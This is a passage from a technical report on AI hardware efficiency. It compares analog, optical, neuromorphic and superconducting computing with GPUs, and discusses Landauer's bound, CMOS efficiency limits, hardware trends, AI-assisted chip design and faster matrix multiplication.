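Noise in a language model's cache does more harm to some tokens' entries than to others. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection*, simulated noisy caches in nine language models, basing the noise on measurements of hundreds of chips. The noise raised average perplexity from 11.06 to 33.91. The first tokens mattered most, because models direct a large share of attention to the opening token regardless of its content. Recent tokens were the next most important. Keeping the entries for the first eight tokens and the latest 120 in digital memory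 brought perplexity back down to 11.95.

The sizes of the models in these studies show how far simulation has run ahead of hardware:

| Work | Largest model named | Weights | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | Image classifier | 11 million | Multiplications measured on a chip |
| Leroux and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Simulated circuits |
| Büchel and colleagues | Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | Simulated noise |
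| Karfakis and Gupta | Phi-4 | 14 billion | Simulated devices and converters |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | Simulation with noise fitted to chips |
| *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing* | DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion | Simulated noise |

### Multiplying with light

Light can also do the multiplication. If a beam of 0.5 milliwatts passes through a modulator that transmits 40% of it, 0.2 milliwatts come out. If a second beam of 0.8 milliwatts passes through a modulator that transmits 25%, 0.2 milliwatts come out again. A detector that receives both beams measures 0.4 milliwatts, which is the dot product of the inputs (0.5, 0.8) and the weights (0.4, 0.25). The light crosses the chip in a fraction of a nanosecond and does not have to charge long wires.

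However, the inputs start as digital numbers, and the next layer usually needs digital numbers again. Each input therefore needs a digital-to-analog converter and a modulator, and each output needs a detector and an analog-to-digital converter. An n × n array does n² multiplications with about 2n of these conversions, so larger arrays do more multiplications per conversion. Changing the weights requires more conversions.

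In a 2025 *Nature* paper, the American company Lightmatter described the most complete optical processor so far. It has four 128 × 128 optical arrays and, according to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, about a million optical components and 50 billion transistors. It ran the image classifier ResNet and the language model BERT without retraining, at close to 32-bit accuracy. Groups of numbers share a scale factor, as in Nvidia's 4-bit formats. The chip also amplifies the analog result so that the analog-to-digital converter (ADC) can register small differences, then divides the digital result by the same factor. This amplification can push very large results beyond the ADC's range.

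Lightmatter's photonic processor does 65.5 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit block format, using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), compared with 1.4 TOPS/W at 16 bits for an H100 GPU from 2022, including the power used by its high-bandwidth memory. The photonic processor is less efficient partly because every optical component needs its own control circuit to correct for temperature. Lightmatter also notes that the energy use of optical computing rises exponentially with precision, which makes 4-bit models a better match.

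Optical components are large. Physics World gives the size of each array as 14 × 24.96 millimeters, or about 47 weights per square millimeter. The four arrays together hold 65,536 weights, so they would have to reload about 122,000 times to produce one token with Llama 3 8B, and each weight would still have to come from DRAM. Computing with light therefore does little for single-user decode. It could be more useful in prefill, which uses each weight for thousands of tokens. Lightmatter says the problem to solve today is connecting chips, and it sells optical links.

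Zhou and Dong (2026), in *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence*, describe a choice between building larger optical multipliers, like Lightmatter's, and keeping the signal in light through a whole network. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes an MIT chip that takes the second approach. To perform the nonlinear step between layers, the chip diverts a little light to detectors, whose current controls the rest of the beam. It classified its inputs in under half a nanosecond with over 92% accuracy, but the network was tiny. Okpara (February 2026), in *Light-based chip claims 100× faster, more efficient performance than Nvidia A100*, covered LightGen, a Chinese chip that generates images.

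Other recent optical processors have been either small or hard to assess. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes one that fits in a standard rack and works with PyTorch, but has only nine inputs and three outputs. The British company Lumai announced in April 2026 that its optical server runs language models with billions of weights in real time, according to Electronics360's *Optical computing system runs billion-parameter LLMs in real time* (2026). If so, optical computing has reached a practical model size before analog memory. Lumai also claims that its server uses up to 90% less energy, but that figure depends on which digital system Lumai compared it with and how much of the server Lumai counted.

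### Spikes, thermal noise and superconductors

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way nerve cells communicate. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs over time and sends a brief signal, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold, so inactive neurons use little energy. In most digital versions, groups of neurons share a nearby memory, according to *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*. Intel's 2024 Hala Point system has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion neurons. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million weights for Loihi 2. In preliminary results, the model was up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small GPU and used half the energy. The researchers had to choose a model without ordinary matrix multiplications, because a standard transformer keeps most of its neurons busy. Large models need many Loihi chips because the weights are kept in SRAM.

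Thermodynamic computers use the random electrical noise that heat produces. Engineers connect circuits so that their fluctuations follow a chosen probability distribution, then read off samples. The American company Normal Computing built a board with eight such circuits that drew random samples and inverted small matrices. Larger benefits are still projections. *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (2026) trains related analog systems to turn noise into data and estimates a roughly tenfold energy saving from a scaling analysis. The main obstacle it describes is that a circuit's physics fixes how its signals evolve, while generative models need more flexibility. To compensate, it adds hidden variables and lets the weights change over time.

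Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance and switch with very little energy. Each switch, called a Josephson junction, is two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. Researchers at Yokohama National University built a working 4-bit processor with about 20,000 junctions, compared with 336 billion transistors in Nvidia's Rubin GPU. The circuits have to stay near 4 degrees above absolute zero, and removing one watt of heat at that temperature takes hundreds of watts of power. Superconducting memory is also far less dense than SRAM, so a large model's weights would have to stay in ordinary memory, and moving them into the cold part would use up much of the energy saved.

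### What a device needs to replace digital chips

A replacement would first need enough capacity. At the 3D NAND chip's density, a model with 2.8 trillion weights would take about 700 dies at the reticle limit, compared with six Rubin GPUs. If the converters and control circuits shrank to the size of the flash above them, about 35 dies would be enough. Commercial flash also has over 300 layers, several times the 48 that IBM and Micron measured. The converters and control circuits, rather than the memory cells, therefore limit this design's capacity.

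*Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes giving up programmability to get more capacity and efficiency. Like Taalas's chips, the hardware would have a single model built into it, but it would be an analog physical system. This would remove the need to write weights, but any manufacturing error would become a permanent part of the model.

Every chip has to match the precision of 4-bit digital formats for as long as it is in use, without the chip-by-chip retraining that NeuRRAM needed. Karfakis and Gupta's method is promising because it prepares a model only once and, in simulation, still works after five days of drift.

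An energy comparison should cover the entire model. When Llama 3 8B serves one user with a 4K context, weights make up 97% of the memory traffic in decode, so a device that eliminated weight traffic could save a lot of energy. With 64 users, weights make up only 32% of the traffic, and the same device would leave the other 68%, which comes from KV caches.

Manufacturers would also have to write the weights quickly. With two devices per weight, Llama 3 8B needs 16 billion devices. Setting them one at a time, at 56 microseconds each, would take about ten days, so a factory or data center would have to program thousands at once. Finally, customers need software that can place a new model on the device without months of work by specialists. The systems from Lightmatter and from Meyer and colleagues already support PyTorch, but FlashAttention needed new low-level programs for each generation of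 Nvidia GPU, even though those chips all use the same kind of digital arithmetic.

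## After 2026: how much improvement is left and where it could come from

New devices are still far from replacing digital chips, so most of the improvement in the next few years has to come from improving the chips already on sale. Several of the methods that made Nvidia's GPUs faster work only once, so the history of those GPUs gives some idea of how much today's chips can still improve.

### Where the last thousandfold came from

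Nvidia's K20X, a GPU from 2012, could do 3.9 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. The H100 can do 4,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers with 2:4 sparsity. Dally's 2023 slides divide this thousandfold rise into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the list to the B200, which has two large dies instead of one.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
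|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 |
| More silicon | | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 |

The factors are rounded, and the actual rise to the B200 was about 5,000-fold. The B200 uses about four times as much power as the K20X, so Dally puts the efficiency gain at 1,250-fold.

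Rubin's 50 petaFLOPS would raise the total improvement to about 12,700 times, but NVIDIA gives that speed for sparse matrices and 35 petaFLOPS for dense ones. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* repeats the claim of a fivefold improvement over Blackwell, which compares sparse arithmetic on Rubin with dense arithmetic on Blackwell. Comparing the same kind of arithmetic on both chips, Rubin is 2.5 times faster for sparse matrices and 3.5 times faster for dense ones.

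Rubin achieves this gain with a newer process, larger matrix instructions and much more power, without shorter numbers or more large dies. Its maximum power of 2,300 watts is about ten times the K20X's, so its peak sparse speed per watt is about 1,300 times the K20X's and hardly more than the B200's. For dense matrices, its speed per watt is about 1.5 times the B200's.

Memory bandwidth improved far less than arithmetic speed. It rose from 250 gigabytes per second on the K20X to 19.2 terabytes per second on Rubin, a factor of 77. Since 4-bit numbers take up an eighth as much space as 32-bit ones, Rubin can read about 600 times as many numbers per second, which is the relevant gain for decode with a single user.

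### Which gains can happen again

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. If each doubles the speed, the two together would make calculations four times as fast. Memory traffic would fall by less, because the scale factors stored with the numbers would not shrink. With one 8-bit scale factor for every 16 values, storage would fall from 4.5 bits per value to 2.5 and then to 1.5, a third as much. Accuracy is a more serious problem, because a 1-bit number can take only two values, such as −1 and 1, and training in 4 bits already makes models slightly worse.

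The gain from complex instructions is nearly exhausted. In Dally's figures, an instruction has a fixed overhead of 30 picojoules, while the arithmetic in an 8-bit matrix instruction uses 160 picojoules. Removing the overhead would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.2. Sparsity could contribute another factor of two if chips kept one of every four values instead of two of every four (the 2:4 pattern), but most laboratories did not use even the 2:4 pattern for weights.

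These factors multiply to about 10 (4 × 1.2 × 2), assuming 1-bit arithmetic works. In 2024 Dally also expected about a tenfold gain from hardware, through better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He expected a further 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient and specialized models.

A better number format can help without using fewer bits. Dally favors logarithmic numbers, which store a value as a power of two with a fractional exponent. To multiply 2^1.5 by 2^2.25, the chip only adds the exponents. In his comparison of 4-bit formats, the largest rounding error was 9% for logarithmic numbers, 13% for floating point and 33% for integers. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder because the chip has to convert them first, but it can do part of the conversion once for a whole sum.

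Lowering the voltage also saves energy. A small Nvidia test chip reached 95.6 TOPS/W in 4-bit arithmetic at 0.46 volts, about six times Rubin's 15 TOPS/W for dense matrices. The comparison favors the test chip, because half of its inputs were zero and it had no HBM or links to other chips to power. Its clock ran at only 152 megahertz at 0.46 volts, compared with 1,760 megahertz at 1.05 volts, so a chip designed around low voltage needs much more silicon to reach the same throughput.

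Manufacturing contributed a factor of three in 12 years, or about 10% a year, and foundry roadmaps do not project a return to the old pace. Software can still make chips faster after they are sold. Dally's 2023 slides report that new software made existing A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on MLPerf training tests within two and a half years.

### Landauer's bound

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which Rolf Landauer of IBM derived in 1961. A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Resetting it to 0 turns two possible states into one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature T, they do so by absorbing heat of at least

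E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

Ordinary logic constantly erases information. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its inputs could have been any of three pairs, and the output doesn't show which. At full power, Rubin uses 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per dense 4-bit operation, about 23 million times the Landauer bound for erasing one bit.

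### The practical limit for CMOS

Most of that gap is out of reach for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all digital chips. A transistor operating at Landauer's bound would make errors constantly, an operation needs many transistors, and the wires between them use energy too. Ho and colleagues estimated a practical ceiling from the following ranges:

| Quantity | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Far enough above Landauer's bound to keep errors rare |
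| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A multiplier has about 300, and typically a tenth switch at once; the upper end allows for control circuits |
| Wire per transistor | 12.5 to 190 nm | About 240 nm today |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | About 2 today |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | About 0.7 today |

This estimate uses the geometric midpoint of each range. Switching 300 transistors at 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules each takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Charging and discharging a wire takes CV², or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, so 300 wires also take about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Even after decades of further miniaturization, wires could therefore use as much energy as transistors.

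Ho and colleagues drew random values from all the ranges and added the two energies. The geometric mean of the resulting efficiencies was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or 4,700 TOPS/W. This is half the value the midpoints give, because in most draws one of the two energies is well above its midpoint and makes up most of the sum. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

"Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors" puts the ceiling at 207 times the H100's efficiency. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so this estimate is based on the assumption that a 4-bit operation takes one sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. Rubin has 4-bit circuits, but its dense 4-bit arithmetic is only about nine times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic. The ceiling is about 310 times Rubin's actual 15 TOPS/W, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 60 to 1,500 times.

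The estimate depends heavily on voltage. Lowering the voltage from 0.6 to 0.1 volts reduces the energy used in the wires 36-fold, but leakage and errors make such low voltages difficult. The estimate also leaves out main memory. At the ceiling, an operation takes about 0.0002 picojoules, while reading a 4-bit number from DRAM takes 20 picojoules at today's 5 picojoules per bit. A chip would have to use each number it reads about 100,000 times before arithmetic took as much energy as memory.

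Ho and colleagues exclude analog, optical and in-memory computing, which could get around parts of the limit. They also exclude reversible logic, which avoids erasing information and recovers most of the energy in its circuits instead of losing it as heat. These circuits lose less energy when they charge their wires more slowly, so a reversible chip would need many more of them to run at the same overall speed. It would also need substantially redesigned devices.

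### Recent trends in efficiency and price

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still puts the improvement at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would reach the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling about 17 years after Rubin.

Nvidia has kept up this pace only by using shorter number formats. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, efficiency at 16 bits rose by only about 24%, whereas the trend would have multiplied it by 3.8. Measured with each chip's shortest format on dense matrices, efficiency rose by a factor of about 5.4. Formats can be halved only twice more, so future chips cannot rely on this for long.

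Total power use has risen despite better efficiency. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, while their performance per watt rose by 34% a year. If these trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts.

Epoch AI also tracks the peak performance buyers get per dollar spent on AI chips. From 2023 to 2025 this rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. The measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip gains nothing by doing twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits. Most of the gain came when Blackwell replaced older GPUs. Performance per dollar rose by 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025.

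By the same measure, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. But the TPU figure is based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. More competition could therefore make computing cheaper even without better chips.

Some hardware improvements don't show up in peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. The first figure also accounts for memory and the links between chips.

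### The thousandfold goal for 2035

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, set a goal of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. The authors come from universities and from companies including Google, Nvidia, AMD and IBM. They have high confidence in a hundredfold gain within five years and moderate confidence in the full thousandfold within six to ten. They divide the goal as follows:

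| Source | Gain in ten years | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and models | 10 times | 26% |
| Chips and how fully they are used | 20 times | 35% |
| Complete systems | 5 times | 17% |
| Together | 1,000 times | 100% |

The part assigned to chips is slightly below Epoch AI's figure of 40% a year, a rate that would give a factor of 29 in ten years. Some of the improvement could come without better chips. Chen and colleagues write that real systems often run at only 5% to 20% of capacity, and they want at least 60%. Raising use to 60% would get 3 to 12 times as much work from the same hardware. The gain per joule would be smaller, because a busy chip uses more power than an idle one.

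If algorithms contribute their share, chips and systems together would have to improve a hundredfold. That is below the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling, so the goal would not require a new kind of device. Without algorithmic gains, hardware would have to improve a thousandfold, about three times the central estimate, and most of the improvement beyond that estimate would probably have to come from outside CMOS.

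A tenfold gain from algorithms looks cautious by recent standards. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3 to 4 each year. At a factor of 3 a year, a tenfold gain would take just over two years. The gain from chips is less certain, because chips would have to keep improving at their recent pace with fewer ways left to shorten the numbers they compute with.

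It will be hard to tell whether the industry has met the goal. Chen and colleagues measure success in "intelligence per joule", which they define as meaningful capability, insight or task performance per unit of energy, but they do not name a test to measure it. A smaller model that answers the same questions counts as progress, but choosing easier questions could count too.

### AI that designs chips

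Chen and colleagues want AI to make chip design at least three times as fast. One of them, Azalia Mirhoseini, co-led the best-known attempt to do this, Google's AlphaChip. The program places a chip's large blocks, mostly memories, one at a time on a grid. A layout scores higher if it has shorter wires and less congestion, and over many layouts the program learns which placements score well.

In 2021 Google reported in *Nature* that this method produced layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than human engineers' layouts. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, an older method based on random changes, usually did better in their tests. Google replied that the researchers had not first trained the program on earlier chips and had given it far too little computing time.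 *Nature* investigated, kept the paper, and added further information in 2024.

Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of TPUs, which suggests that its engineers find it useful. But outsiders cannot repeat the tests on Google's confidential designs, so it is unclear whether AlphaChip is better than the best alternatives. The direct energy saving is also likely to be small. Google has reported wires about 3% to 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts, and if wires use half of a chip's power, making all of them 6% shorter would reduce the chip's power use by 3%.

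Google described a wider use of AI in its 2026 talk on the TPU 8t and 8i. According to ServeTheHome, AI models reduced the 8t's power use and saved area on both chips, which made room for more cores. The report does not give the share of the 8t's efficiency gain over Ironwood that came from AI.

### Faster matrix multiplication

A better algorithm could also reduce the number of operations in a matrix multiplication. The usual method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains that a method for small matrices can also speed up large ones. A program divides each large matrix into four blocks, treats each block as a single entry, and uses the same method again to multiply the blocks.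 Strassen's method then takes about n^2.81 operations.

Alman and Li define the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, as the smallest power of n that any method for multiplying n × n matrices can approach. Decades of work had lowered the best upper bound to 2.371339, and the only known lower bound was 2. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier reported the result that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI had published a method with that exponent in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November paper adds a proof that no method can have a lower exponent, and a version written for the proof checker Lean confirms that value of ω.

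For n = 4,096, n³ is 512 times as large as n^2.25. But the exponent describes only how the work grows for very large matrices, and it leaves out constant factors that can be enormous. At this size, the new method would save operations only if its constant factor were below about 512. According to University of Illinois lecture notes written before the new proof, the theoretically fast methods known then all grew out of a technique whose extra steps make it less practical.

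Even a single step of Strassen's much simpler method may not help on a GPU. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it removes an eighth of Rubin's 34 microseconds of 16-bit arithmetic, or about 4 microseconds. But it also requires 18 additions of half-size matrices, which take about 24 microseconds if each addition reads from and writes to main memory. Under these assumptions, the step saves time only for matrices larger than about 22,500 × 22,500. Programmers can lower that threshold by doing the additions while loading tiles.

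Short number formats make such methods harder to use. Strassen's method adds matrix entries before multiplying them, and the sum of two 4-bit numbers often does not fit in 4 bits. For example, 6 + 4 = 10 exceeds the largest value in Nvidia's 4-bit format.

Memory also limits the benefit, because reading and writing the matrices takes about 5 microseconds. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the multiplication would be less than seven times as fast. Decoding for a single user would gain nothing, since it multiplies a matrix by a vector. The new method is therefore unlikely to change chip designs soon, unless researchers find versions of it with small constant factors.

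### Specialized chips and changing models

Specialized chips offer the largest gains over CPUs. According to Dally, accelerators can achieve gains of up to 10,000 times on simple operations by reducing the overhead of instructions. GPUs already avoid most of that overhead by using matrix instructions, and a specialized arithmetic circuit may be only about twice as efficient as a GPU's. Chips such as Groq's and Taalas's gain more by changing where the weights are stored.

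If general-purpose chips improve by 40% a year, they improve by a factor of 1.96 in two years, so a specialized chip with a twofold advantage loses almost all of it by arriving two years late. Yazdanbakhsh estimates that hardware takes two to three years to develop, not counting the time for its software to mature, while machine learning algorithms often change within weeks or months. He warns that hardware designed for the transformers of 2020 may not suit later kinds of attention or longer contexts.

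This problem is worse for a chip with one model built into it. Suppose the chip is ten times as efficient as a GPU, and that each year new models need a third as much computation as the year before for answers of the same quality. A GPU running the newest model would match the chip's efficiency in about two years, even if GPUs did not improve.

Models have changed a great deal from AlexNet to today's language models, but matrix multiplication has dominated their computation throughout, so designers have taken little risk in building circuits for it. They have had more trouble predicting how much memory new models would need, which other operations would become bottlenecks, and how chips would have to exchange data. Yazdanbakhsh suggests adding a flexible engine for new operations, even if this makes chips somewhat less efficient. That would also weaken the hardware lottery.

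Programmers also have to tune software for each new chip. Chen and colleagues note that new accelerators often arrive before this work is finished for the previous generation. Ibarra and colleagues expect Nvidia's move from Rubin to Feynman to require rewriting many kernels.

Chen and colleagues hope that chips can be designed three times as fast. That would shorten the design time, which Yazdanbakhsh puts at two to three years, to between 8 and 12 months. Manufacturing a chip on an advanced process also takes several months, and AI design tools do little to shorten that. Chips will therefore still need programmable parts to run algorithms that appear after the design is finished.
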